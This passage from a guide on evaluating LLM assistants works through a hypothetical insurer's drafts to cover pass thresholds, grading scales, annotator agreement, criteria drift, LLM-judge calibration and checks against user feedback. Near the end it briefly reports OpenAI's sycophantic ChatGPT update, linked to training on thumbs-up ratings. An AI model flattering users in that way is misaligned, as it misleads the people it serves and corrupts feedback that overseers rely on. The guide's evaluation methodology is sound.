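- The neutral version left the matter open.

They then measured how often a verdict stayed the same across all three. In seven of eight combinations of subject, judge and answering model, verdicts were most stable when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation. Compared with judging each criterion separately, judging them all in one request made verdicts less stable in six of the eight combinations and less accurate in seven. The two judges were fairly small models, and "accurate" means that they agreed with larger models, not with people. Still, the insurer could easily try a separate request for each criterion.

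A judge that ignored its instruction would give perfectly stable verdicts, so stability is not necessarily the strength that Zhang and colleagues take it to be. A team with a reason to be conservative wants the instruction to change the verdicts on borderline drafts. A better test is to have the owner of the evaluation target label 20 borderline drafts and see which instruction brings the judge's verdicts closest to hers.

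The choice between a conservative and a permissive rule should depend on what happens if the reader misses the hint. A policyholder who overlooks an implied approval requirement could lose the payment for the repairs, so the insurer should judge that criterion conservatively. The insurer can be permissive about whether a reply acknowledges that the policyholder has had a bad week.

### What score is good enough

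The rules so far determine whether a single output passes. A team also needs a threshold for the whole system, which is the share of outputs that must pass before it can go into use. IMDA's Starter Kit gives no universal figure, because an error in a poetry application matters much less than one in a medical chatbot. Each organisation has to set its own threshold, and IMDA advises doing so before testing. Otherwise, a team that gets 87% may decide afterwards that 85% is enough.

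The guidance allows changes after testing if the team has evidence for them and records them. A team might raise the threshold if the failures are more harmful than it expected, or lower it if a later safeguard catches them. At the insurer, the handlers who read every draft are one such safeguard.

For severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends "hard gates", which are requirements the system must meet to pass at all. If a benchmark tests for illegal content or dangerous replies about self-harm, the acceptable number of failures is zero. The developer has to fix each known failure and test again. IMDA acknowledges that passing does not prove the system is safe. If 300 test questions produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

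If there is no absolute standard, the team can compare the system with something else, such as the people who did the work before, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version. For the insurer, the most informative comparison would be with its own handlers. They could answer 200 test questions without the assistant, and a colleague could grade their replies and the assistant's without knowing which were which. If 88% of the handlers' replies passed, a 95% threshold for the assistant would be higher than the company's own staff achieve. A previous version is easier to test but a poor standard if nobody was happy with it.

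Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines an overall threshold with hard gates. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies, and by default at least 95% of the responses must be safe, so a chatbot that answered every prompt could give 80 unsafe replies and still reach the threshold. The service's developers accept some failures because most users won't attempt sophisticated attacks and no system can resist every one. But even a single reply that gives harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens requires investigation, so someone has to read the failures even when the system passes. IMDA similarly notes that when a system is 99% accurate, the remaining 1% may be dangerous.

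A measured rate just above the threshold isn't strong evidence that the true rate is above it. If 182 of 200 drafts pass, the measured rate is 91%, plus or minus four points. An insurer that wanted to be reasonably sure the true rate exceeds 90% would need about 189 passes out of 200. The insurer should decide in advance whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or to the lower end of the range.

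The threshold also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³), if the attempts are independent. It recommends measuring this where customers expect reliable behaviour every time. If each policyholder gets one reply, the ordinary pass rate still gives the share who get a good one. The insurer can use repeated runs to check whether two people with the same question would get equally good answers.

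### Pass or fail, or a graded scale

The filter company's judges gave scores from 0 to 10, while the judge in the AI Act challenge gave only passes and fails. Many practitioners prefer pass or fail. *AI Evals* argues that people using a scale disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, choose middle values to avoid hard decisions, and take longer to score. Wu reports that Instacart found true-or-false criteria more consistent than a scale from 1 to 10 and closer to human judgement, though the article gives no figures for the comparison.

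Husain and Shankar also claim that graded scales need larger samples to detect a difference. This is doubtful if labellers use the scale consistently, because turning a score into a pass or fail discards information. In their example, the average score rises from 3.2 to 3.7. If scores follow a rough bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the team needs about 63 drafts from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it records only whether each draft scored at least 3.5, it needs about 97 from each. The better argument for pass or fail is that labellers often don't use scales consistently.

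The framework in a May 2026 report by Resaro and the non-profit Partnership on AI rates each quality on five levels, according to *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. The two organizations also point out that what counts as "good enough" depends on the context. Graded results help here because a hospital and a shop can apply different minimums to the same test report.

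A team that grades on a scale has to choose its range. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 12 graduate students and several language models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models' scores agreed best with the students' on the 0 to 5 scale. The study didn't test pass or fail grading, so it can't show whether a scale works better than pass or fail.

Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings were more stable in seven of eight combinations, both when the researchers repeated the same request and when they changed the instruction. But the stability measure favours ratings. If a rating moves from 6 to 7, stability falls by 0.1, whereas a verdict that changes from false to true lowers it by 1. With a pass mark of 7, either change would alter whether the draft passes. The ratings were also not consistently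 more accurate than the verdicts. They were more useful for training models, where small distinctions between answers help, but the insurer only has to decide whether to send a reply.

Some qualities have no natural pass mark. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends pass or fail for objective criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and comparison for subjective ones, such as which of two summaries is more concise. Labellers should be able to declare a tie, since forcing a choice between nearly identical texts adds noise. Comparison works for choosing between two versions of the assistant, but the better of two drafts may still not be good enough to send.

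Pass-or-fail criteria don't prevent a team from recording degrees of quality, because it can count them. *AI Evals* suggests replacing a rating for accuracy with a separate check for each expected fact, so a draft might include four out of five. Suppose the insurer has eight yes-or-no criteria, including the handler's deal-breakers. Labellers find the following in 200 drafts:

| Faults in the draft | Drafts |
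|---|---|
| None | 140 |
| One minor fault | 30 |
| Two or more minor faults | 10 |
| One deal-breaker and no other fault | 14 |
| One deal-breaker and at least one minor fault | 6 |

If a draft must pass all eight criteria, the pass rate is 70%. If it must pass any seven, the rate is 92%, but 14 of the passing drafts contain a deal-breaker. If it can have one minor fault but no deal-breaker, the rate is 85%. This last rule suits the insurer best, because it blocks all 20 drafts with a deal-breaker and accepts the 30 usable drafts that the first rule rejects. The handler should also report that 10% of drafts contain a deal-breaker, since the 85% pass rate doesn't separate those from drafts that fail only because they are incomplete.

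Finally, the team must decide what to record when a criterion doesn't apply. Microsoft (2026) recommends a third verdict, "skipped", because otherwise a judge has to rule on something that isn't there and will do so inconsistently. One of the insurer's criteria requires a reply refusing cover to explain how to challenge the decision. Suppose that 20 of 100 drafts refuse cover and ten of those leave out the explanation. If the other 80 count as passes, the criterion has a pass rate of 90%. If the judge skips them, the rate is 50%, which is the figure that matters to customers who are refused cover.

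## Trying the definitions on a small sample

The insurer now has criteria and a rule for combining them, but it doesn't know whether two people would apply them the same way. It can find out with a pilot annotation, a small round of labelling that tests the definitions before the insurer pays for a large one.

### Booking.com's procedure

The travel company Booking.com spent a year building LLM judges and then published the procedure it uses to get reliable human labels for them. MLOps Community's *LLM Evaluation* (2025) reprints it. The basic version has four steps:

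1. The team defines the quality with the business owner, preferably as a yes-or-no question or a choice between a few classes. It then writes labelling instructions that avoid vague words such as "major" or "a few", include scored examples and edge cases, and list the tools labellers may use.
2. Business owners or technical staff label about 50 examples, and a group of domain experts reviews the labels. If the experts find errors or disagree, the team updates the definition and repeats the pilot until everyone agrees.
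3. One person labels a full set of 500 to 1,000 examples, with the reviewed pilot as guidance.
4. An expert checks about 10% of those labels. If more than 10% of the checked labels are wrong, the team repeats the labelling.

The full set is large because the team typically uses half of it to improve the judge's instructions and keeps the other half to test the judge. With 500 examples, the test half has 250, so a measured agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four points.

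Booking.com tells pilot labellers to follow the instructions without using any prior knowledge. The labellers may be business owners who know the subject, but an LLM judge will have only the written text. At the invented insurer, a claims handler who reads "mentions any exclusion that decides the case" already knows which exclusions usually matter, so she may label every draft correctly from memory. The insurer should also give the 50 drafts, the instructions and the policy to someone from another department. If that person's labels differ from the handler's, the instructions probably leave out something she knows.

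A repeated pilot should use new drafts, because people who have just argued about 50 drafts will remember the answers. The procedure doesn't specify whether to do this. Even if the experts agree on all 50 new drafts, their disagreement rate across all drafts could still be as high as 6% (with 95% confidence).

The final check is also less strict than it looks. If the full set has 500 labels, the expert checks 50. If five of those are wrong, the sample error rate is exactly 10% and the labels pass, but the true error rate could be from about 4% to 21%. Ten errors in 100 checked labels would narrow that range to about 6% to 17%.

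### Measuring agreement between two experts

Suppose the claims handler who owns the insurer's target and a second handler label the 50 pilot drafts separately.

| | Second handler passes | Second handler fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner passes | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Owner fails | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 12 | 50 |

They give the same verdict on 42 of 50 drafts, so their raw agreement is 84%. But both of them pass most drafts, which means they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

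kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The owner passes 80% of drafts and her colleague 76%. By chance, both would pass a draft 60.8% of the time (0.80 × 0.76) and both would fail it 4.8% of the time (0.20 × 0.24), so chance agreement is 65.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.656) ÷ (1 − 0.656), or about 0.53, which means the handlers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

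A similar gap appears in published work. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models classified medical grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative. Their raw agreement was 80%, but 65% agreement was expected by chance, so a multi-rater version of kappa was only about 0.43.

Kappa also depends on how many drafts are bad. In every row of the table below, the experts disagree on eight of 50 drafts. In the first and last rows, each expert is stricter on four of the eight.

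| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 | 8 | 84% | 0.68 |
| 35 | 7 | 8 | 84% | 0.53 |
| 42 | 0 | 8 | 84% | −0.09 |

Although raw agreement doesn't show it, the experts in the last row never fail the same draft, so the pilot provides no evidence that they agree on what makes a draft bad.

A kappa from 50 drafts is imprecise. The insurer's 0.53 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.24 to 0.83, so it would be a mistake to approve or reject the definitions because kappa is just above or below a cut-off. The drafts themselves are more informative. Of the 15 that at least one handler failed, both failed only seven. The owner should also compare the reasons for those seven, because kappa counts two fails as agreement even if she failed the draft for a missing exclusion and her colleague failed it for its tone. If the handlers label each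 criterion separately, they can see which definition causes the disagreement.

### Unclear definitions and different values

According to MLOps Community, Booking.com holds that low agreement among experts usually means the definition is ambiguous. But experts can also disagree because they lack information about the case, or because they understand the definition and want a different one.

Statistics alone rarely identify why raters disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 cases from HealthBench in which two to five physicians had judged whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them. Removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so strict or lenient individuals weren't the main reason. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the medical conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, while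 genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the rest depended on the individual case in ways the researchers couldn't predict.

The right remedy depends on whether individual raters are uncertain or raters disagree with each other. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) measured the two separately when groups of people rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. For the 10% of items with the most individual uncertainty, adding context reduced that uncertainty by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. For the 10% with the most disagreement, having people discuss the items and write new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% and 11%, respectively. But adding context to every item raised disagreement by 2% to 4%, apparently because the extra information gave people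 more to disagree about.

The insurer's handlers can work out why they disagreed on the eight items by talking them through. Each should write down the reason for their verdict before hearing the other's, then say what wording in the definition would change that verdict.

| Typical reason | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "I couldn't tell how long the pipe had been leaking." | Missing information | Show labellers and the judge the earlier messages |
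| "I thought a link to the exclusion counted as mentioning it." | Unclear definition | Add a rule and an example |
| "I know what the rule requires, and I think it's wrong." | Different values | The owner decides and records the objection |

Suppose two of the eight splits come from missing information, four from unclear wording and two from values. In one of the splits over values, the draft asks when the leak began and mentions that the policy excludes leaks lasting more than 14 days. The owner passes it because policyholders are entitled to know the terms. Her colleague, who used to investigate fraud, fails it because stating the limit before getting the date invites a false answer. They interpret the draft the same way, so clearer wording won't make them agree.

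If it's unclear whether the handlers disagree about wording or values, each can label ten new drafts by the other's rule. If the owner can reliably predict her colleague's labels, she understands his rule but disagrees with it. If she can't, at least one of them hasn't explained their rule clearly enough.

When the disagreement is about values, the owner should choose a rule so that labelling can continue, but keep the other view on record. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, cites a growing literature in which researchers argue that a single correct label can hide several defensible expert judgements. If the rule affects many drafts, the insurer can report the pass rate under both versions.

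Booking.com lists three ways to treat examples on which labellers still disagree, and they give different results. If the insurer labelled its eight disputed drafts "not sure", 70% of all drafts would pass, 14% would fail and 16% would be unsure. If it discarded them, 83% would pass (35 of 42). If it gave each one a random verdict and half the usual weight, between 76% and 85% would pass. Discarding them is the riskiest option when testing a judge, because it removes borderline drafts that the judge is also likely to find hard.

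### Criteria drift

The main objection to defining criteria first is that people discover what they want by judging outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift" and describes it as a catch-22, because people also need criteria to grade the outputs.

In one study, nine people who had built language model applications at work used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. They had up to 40 minutes to create checks for a system that read tweets, picked out up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities from each, and described each entity in a sentence. The system's instructions included a rule against extracting hashtags.

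Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they found an unexpected fault, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, started by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. The hashtag rule was also ambiguous. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want the system to extract Nike at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which only looked for the symbol.

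Another participant twice failed an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A judge based on those labels would learn the wrong standard, even though the labels would look reliable. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found it very useful, and one who hadn't done so said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would settle the criteria, which they compare to legal standards that courts keep refining with new cases. The study supports the first conclusion better than the second. The sessions were short, and the researchers supplied the task, so participants had no customers or professional rules to draw on. A claims handler with years of experience may start with firmer criteria.

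Later studies found drift in other settings. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for tasks such as sorting patients by urgency and screening job candidates. These participants also worked out their criteria step by step, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2024 study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

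Szymanski and colleagues provide a better test because they studied dietitians and mathematics teachers judging answers in their own fields. These experts wrote detailed criteria from the request alone, then wrote slightly more, on average, after reading the answers. Some of the later criteria corrected real faults. One dietitian wanted an answer to call the added sugar "high" instead of "likely high" when it exceeded 20% of the recommended daily value. Other later criteria matched something the expert had just seen. After reading an answer that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, an expert added a requirement to say right away whether a product was ideal.

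The researchers therefore ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is overfitting, meaning tailoring criteria to the particular answers on the screen. Their study can't separate the two. It also can't show how much participants would have changed their criteria unprompted, because the researchers asked them to refine or add criteria at that stage.

Judgements can also vary when the criteria stay fixed. In Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice on identical scales, typically about three weeks apart. Their overall ratings had a consistency of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. Clarity ratings were among the least consistent, but the importance the raters gave to each quality stayed about the same. Between the two rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned a system that selects AI-generated ideas to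 the first set of ratings. The system's apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. The average change was 0.44 points out of 10 and could have been due to chance, so the study is better evidence that people are inconsistent than that their standards move in one direction.

For the insurer, the main danger is that the handler's standard gradually shifts towards what the assistant usually writes. If most drafts say only that "some water damage may be excluded", she may fail the first ten such drafts and pass the fortieth, without having decided that vague exclusions are acceptable.

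### Draft, label, revise, freeze, relabel

The insurer can let its criteria change early on and then freeze them. The owner writes the first version of the criteria before she sees any outputs, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend for experts. This version will be incomplete, but it records what she wanted before the assistant's outputs could influence her. She and her colleague then label 50 of the assistant's drafts and revise the definitions.

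Each revision to a definition needs a reason, and one that turns failures into passes deserves particular suspicion. The owner can test such a revision by asking whether she would accept the same reply from a new member of staff. If she wouldn't, she has probably become used to the fault.

She should also decide in advance when to stop revising. One possible rule is to stop after two consecutive rounds of 50 new drafts lead to no change in the definitions. A fault that occurs in 5% of drafts is almost certain to appear in those 100, but one that occurs in 1% has only a 63% chance, so the rule can't guarantee that the criteria are complete.

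Next, the owner freezes the definitions and gives them a version number and a date. Ideas that come up during the main round of labelling go on a list for the next version. The team should calculate its results from drafts that nobody used to revise the definitions, since criteria adjusted to fit 50 drafts will work well on those drafts. The same problem affects Attune, the tool that Chopra and colleagues built after watching the 12 practitioners. Users score examples themselves while they adjust the scoring rules, and the tool tracks how closely its scores match theirs. Users can then see whether a change helped, but a final test still needs examples that didn't guide the changes.

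Some changes to a definition can't wait for the next version. Suppose the owner has labelled the first 300 of 600 drafts, and 255 pass (85%). She then notices that the policy pays in full only if the policyholder tries to limit the damage, so a reply about a pipe that is still leaking must say to turn off the water. Under the new definition, 225 of the remaining 300 drafts pass (75%). The combined pass rate of 80% mixes two definitions, and the assistant appears to have got worse halfway through.

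She has to relabel some of the earlier drafts. The new definition is stricter, so every earlier failure still fails, and she only needs to reread the passes that concern a pipe that is still leaking. Suppose there are 50 of these and 27 leave out the advice. The first batch then falls to 228 passes (76%), and the combined rate is 75.5%.

The team needs to give the judge the new definition and switch to the new labels at the same time. If the team updated only the judge's instructions, a judge that made no mistakes would appear to be wrong on 27 of the first 300 drafts, or 9%.

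To check her own consistency, the owner can mix 20 drafts from earlier rounds into each new batch without marking them. If she reverses her verdict on several and the definition hasn't changed, she should reread the definition and her old reasons before labelling any more.

### Calibrating a judge with experts' reasons

Once the definitions are stable, experts can calibrate an LLM judge, which means adjusting it until its verdicts match theirs. In AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot, Shahul E.S., a co-founder of the testing firm Ragas, recommends choosing one to three qualities to judge for each kind of response, such as correctness and citation accuracy for a system that answers from documents. Like *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, he prefers pass or fail for clear-cut qualities and comparison for subjective ones. He also accepts a numerical score if partial credit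 has a definite meaning, for example if 0.5 means that half the citations are wrong.

The insurer has eight criteria, more than he advises. Three participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues struggled to keep all their criteria in mind while grading, so the handlers could go through the drafts more than once and judge two or three criteria each time.

Shahul's most useful advice, which Husain also gives, is to collect a reason with every label. Suppose the owner and the judge both fail a draft. The owner fails it because it promises payment, but the judge misreads the excess and flags an error that isn't there. Because their verdicts agree, only the reasons show that the judge was wrong about the excess and missed the promise.

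Experts' reasons can also go into the judge's instructions as worked examples. The insurer must then leave the drafts used in those examples out of the judge's test, or the test will partly measure whether the judge can copy an answer it already has. Booking.com avoids this by keeping every example from its full labelled set out of the judge's instructions. The insurer could take its worked examples from the pilot drafts instead.

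Shahul also recommends building a viewing screen for the task that is fast to use and stores labels and comments consistently. The insurer's screen could show the policyholder's message, the draft, the relevant clause and the current schedule side by side. If this cut the time per draft from three minutes to two, it would save more than eight hours over 500 drafts.

AI Verify Foundation warns that organisations underestimate how much time they will need from their experts, and four of the pilot's 17 pairs had difficulty getting access to theirs. At two minutes per draft, three pilot rounds would take each of the insurer's handlers five hours, and labelling 500 drafts would take one person about 17 hours. The head of claims should agree to those hours before the work begins, because handlers who have to fit it in between calls will probably stop writing reasons.

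### What to write down before measuring

The LLJ Cards by Chehbouni and colleagues offer a ready-made record of these decisions. They contain 45 questions in five groups, covering the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final judge and the evaluation of its results. The questions come from a review of research on measurement and evaluation, and the paper doesn't report a trial with working teams. A small team probably won't answer all 45, but it could fit the most important ones on a page. The insurer's page might look like this, with the questions slightly reworded:

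| Question | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to evaluate? | Whether a draft is right about cover and contains what the policyholder needs to act |
| How did you choose and check the criteria? | Interviews with staff and policyholders, then pilot rounds of 50 drafts with two handlers |
| What do the criteria miss? | Style in Spanish and Polish, and messages that mention illness or injury |
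| Whose values do they embed? | The owner's. A colleague objects to stating the 14-day limit before asking for the date |
| How did you create the test set, and does it include hard cases? | 400 random drafts, plus 100 difficult ones reported separately |
| When did you stop revising? | After two rounds without a change |
| Did the criteria change after you tuned the judge? | Yes, once. Version 4 defines "mentions an exclusion" |
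| What harm could a wrong result cause? | The insurer might stop checking drafts that lead policyholders to give up valid claims |
| How will you maintain the evaluation? | The owner relabels 50 drafts each quarter and after any change to the policy |

Chehbouni and colleagues recommend including both random and difficult drafts in the trial set, because hard cases expose weaknesses early. Evaluators should report a separate pass rate for each group, as with languages, because a combined rate would hide the difference between them.

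The cards also include the question of whether a team should evaluate a concept at all. As a doubtful case, the paper mentions psychological tests designed for people and then applied to language models. If the insurer's marketing department asked for a score for how much the assistant cares about policyholders, the team could decline and instead measure whether a reply acknowledges the damage to the policyholder's home.

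The owner should date the page, add the pass threshold and circulate the page before anyone labels the main set. She has to fill in the stopping rule before the first pilot round, because if she chose it afterwards, she could stop at the round with the highest agreement.

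## Checking the chosen target against real use

The insurer's pass rate can't show that the target is wrong, because the rate is calculated from the target's own definitions. To check the target, the team has to compare its verdicts with evidence from people who use the answers and have never read the criteria.

### Judges and shoppers at Trendyol

Trendyol, Türkiye's largest online marketplace, has an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about products. It finds similar past questions and bases its reply on their answers. Türkmen and Keleş (2026), in *Whom to Trust?*, compared shoppers' ratings of about 150,000 replies with the verdicts of LLM judges.

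Shoppers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If they were dissatisfied, they could choose one of four reasons: the reply was incomplete, unclear, irrelevant or misleading. The judges made the same two decisions, but they also saw the retrieved answers, the assistant's instructions and ten worked examples. The last four columns below show how often each reason came up among the replies that shoppers or a judge found unsatisfactory.

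| | Satisfied | Agreement with shoppers | Kappa | Incomplete | Unclear | Irrelevant | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 77.2% | – | – | 62.3% | 15.7% | 7.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.15 | 37.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 62.0% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.23 | 45.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 73.5% | 0.20 | 45.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 52.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.27 | 59.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 39.2% |

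Three of the judges came within four percentage points of the shoppers' overall satisfaction rate, but they often disagreed with shoppers about individual replies. A program that marked every reply as satisfactory would have found no bad replies, yet it would have agreed with shoppers 77.2% of the time, more often than any of the judges did.

The judges hardly ever called a reply unclear, although shoppers gave this reason for almost one in six of the replies they disliked. Türkmen and Keleş recommend having several judges vote and combining the result with user feedback. Voting alone wouldn't solve this, because all four judges tend to miss unclear replies.

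The researchers think the judges called more replies misleading because they could see the retrieved answers. The instructions may also have contributed, since judges had to penalise anything the retrieved answers didn't support and treat "I am sorry, I do not know" as correct when those answers weren't good enough. A shopper who asks whether a coat is waterproof will probably be dissatisfied with that reply, but a judge following the instructions should mark it correct. The column labelled "satisfied" therefore partly measures whether the retrieved answers support the reply.

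Shoppers and the judges differed most when the search had found little relevant material. Shoppers were satisfied with 61.1% of these replies, and the judges with between 35.4% and 53.4%. Türkmen and Keleş consider the shoppers' ratings unreliable here, because shoppers couldn't see how little the assistant had to go on. A shopper who is wrongly told that a charger fits their phone has no reason to complain until it arrives. User ratings are therefore better evidence that a reply was clear and complete than that it was correct.

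The study covers one marketplace and only shoppers who chose to give a rating. The margins of error also imply that Gemini and Claude each judged only about 10,000 replies. Newer judges might agree with shoppers more often, but not if their instructions still define a good reply differently from the way shoppers do.

### What staff edits show

The insurer's handlers read every draft, so their edits are the earliest sign that someone who knows the work wanted a different reply. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India reviewed model-written answers to 144 questions about cataract surgery. They changed 34 answers when they could edit the text directly. In another condition, they told the model what to change. Across both conditions, the researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and nine rewordings. Many edits adapted a generic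 answer to local practice, which a criterion such as "medically accurate" might not cover.

An unedited draft is weaker evidence. One doctor left in advice to wait a week before washing one's hair because the draft was "not completely wrong", although he would have told patients to wait two weeks. Reviewers can also miss omissions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that these may be particularly hard to identify. A low edit rate is therefore a poor measure of whether drafts leave out exclusions.

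Staff may also ignore a good draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of AI drafts, but the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Even when staff use a draft, it may not save them work. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves.

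The insurer can learn more by asking handlers for reasons. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb with 40 support agents. In more than 5,000 cases, the agents recorded whether they used a draft and why, whether the retrieved documents were relevant, and what information was missing. The timing of their notes made a difference only for missing information. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes on missing information that agents wrote during the conversation, and 63.9% of those they wrote afterwards. A handler should therefore note a missing clause straight away, but can explain a change of wording later.

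### Complaints, ratings and repeat questions

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but they can't show how often the system fails. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, skews towards severe problems and rarely includes an explanation. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that developers at Google rated only 0.6% of their exchanges with a coding assistant. A language model detected approval or frustration, mostly frustration, in the developers' next messages after about 8% of exchanges. Its labels matched people's in 75% of a checked sample.

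A policyholder who gives up a valid claim may never complain, so each month a handler could recheck 50 replies that refused cover and received no response.

Some complaints don't reveal a fault in the reply. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations as relevant to everyone who asks the same question.

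The same study shows why a team shouldn't dismiss a complaint because its judge rated the reply highly. Two models revised replies with and without the user's feedback. The researchers took the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, and had a judge that wasn't given the feedback choose between the two revisions. The judge chose the fixed reply in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are uncertain, because the automated check of whether a revision fixed the problem agreed poorly with people (a kappa of 0.24). For replies that the researchers deliberately broke, the check agreed with people much better (0.81), and the judge chose the fixed reply in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

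Repeat questions are also ambiguous. A policyholder who asks about the excess twice may have received an unclear answer, distrusted a correct one or forgotten it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes between rephrasing a request, pointing out an error and asking for missing information. The insurer could sort repeat questions this way, but someone would still have to read the original reply. *TRACE* (2026) treats an abruptly ended session as a strong sign of dissatisfaction. This seems unreliable for the insurer, since a policyholder who only wanted one figure may leave as soon as they have it.

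Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise models for going along with inappropriate requests. Ratings are even less useful as a check if the team has trained the system on them. OpenAI's sycophantic update included a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy.

### Requests the evaluation left out

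The insurer should also count incoming messages by language and topic, including those the assistant declined, and compare the counts with its test set. If 8% of messages are about storm damage but only two of 500 test questions are, the evaluation gives almost no information about how well the assistant handles storm questions. The counts don't measure the quality of the replies or how many people gave up before writing.

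OpenAI learned from the same episode that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This hadn't been a primary focus, and the company had seen less of it a year earlier. Excluding a use from evaluation can be reasonable at launch and become a mistake as people's use changes, even if the system stays the same.

### Thirty rewrites among 200 passing drafts

Suppose the insurer takes 200 drafts that passed its evaluation and finds that handlers rewrote 30 of them. The handlers hadn't seen the judge's verdicts, which might otherwise have discouraged them from making changes.

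The owner of the target first sets aside any change that another handler wouldn't have made. For each remaining change, she looks for a criterion that covers the fault it corrected. If one exists and the draft meets it as worded, the definition is wrong. If the draft doesn't meet it, the judge made a mistake. If no criterion covers the fault, she checks the record of exclusions to see whether the team left the quality out on purpose or never thought of it.

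| Reason for the rewrite | Drafts | Invented example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | 9 | The draft doesn't tell the policyholder to keep the broken pipe for inspection | Add a criterion |
| Badly defined criterion | 7 | The draft gives an excess from the schedule, but a higher one applies to water damage | Rewrite the definition |
| Wrongly excluded quality | 4 | A stiff Polish sentence reads as an accusation | Reconsider the exclusion |
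| Judge's mistake | 3 | The draft promises payment, and the judge missed it | Correct the judge |
| Personal taste | 7 | The handler changed "Kind regards" to "Best wishes" | None |

To judge how serious the four rewritten Polish drafts are, the owner needs to know how many of the 200 drafts were in Polish. If there were ten, handlers rewrote 40% of them. The true share could be from 12% to 74%, so she should have a Polish speaker read more Polish drafts. But she can no longer assume that the faults are rare and do little harm, which are two of the conditions for leaving style out of the evaluation.

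Seven of the 30 edited drafts were changed only for taste, so the other 23 (11.5% of the 200) should have failed. If the reported pass rate was 85%, the corrected rate would be about 75% (0.85 × 0.885), or lower if the handlers missed any errors. To check, the owner could have a colleague reread 50 of the 170 unedited drafts with the policy open. If two contain an error, about seven of the 170 probably do, although the true number could be from two to about 20.

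She should also look at drafts that failed the criterion but that handlers sent unchanged. Either the criterion is too strict or the handlers missed the fault.

### When to reopen the target

Some changes should prompt a review before any complaints arrive. For the insurer, these would include:

| Change | What to review |
|---|---|
| A new language | Correctness and style in that language, and whether the judge can assess them |
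| A new set of documents, such as travel policies | Required facts and deal-breakers, since a cancelled flight raises different questions from a burst pipe |
| A new group of users, such as landlords | What they need to do after reading a reply |
| A new model | Every quality the team left out because the old model rarely failed on it |
| Replies that go out unread | Every exclusion that relied on a handler catching the fault |

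A new model may also be better in ways that the old tests don't measure. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. The company then built a new evaluation.

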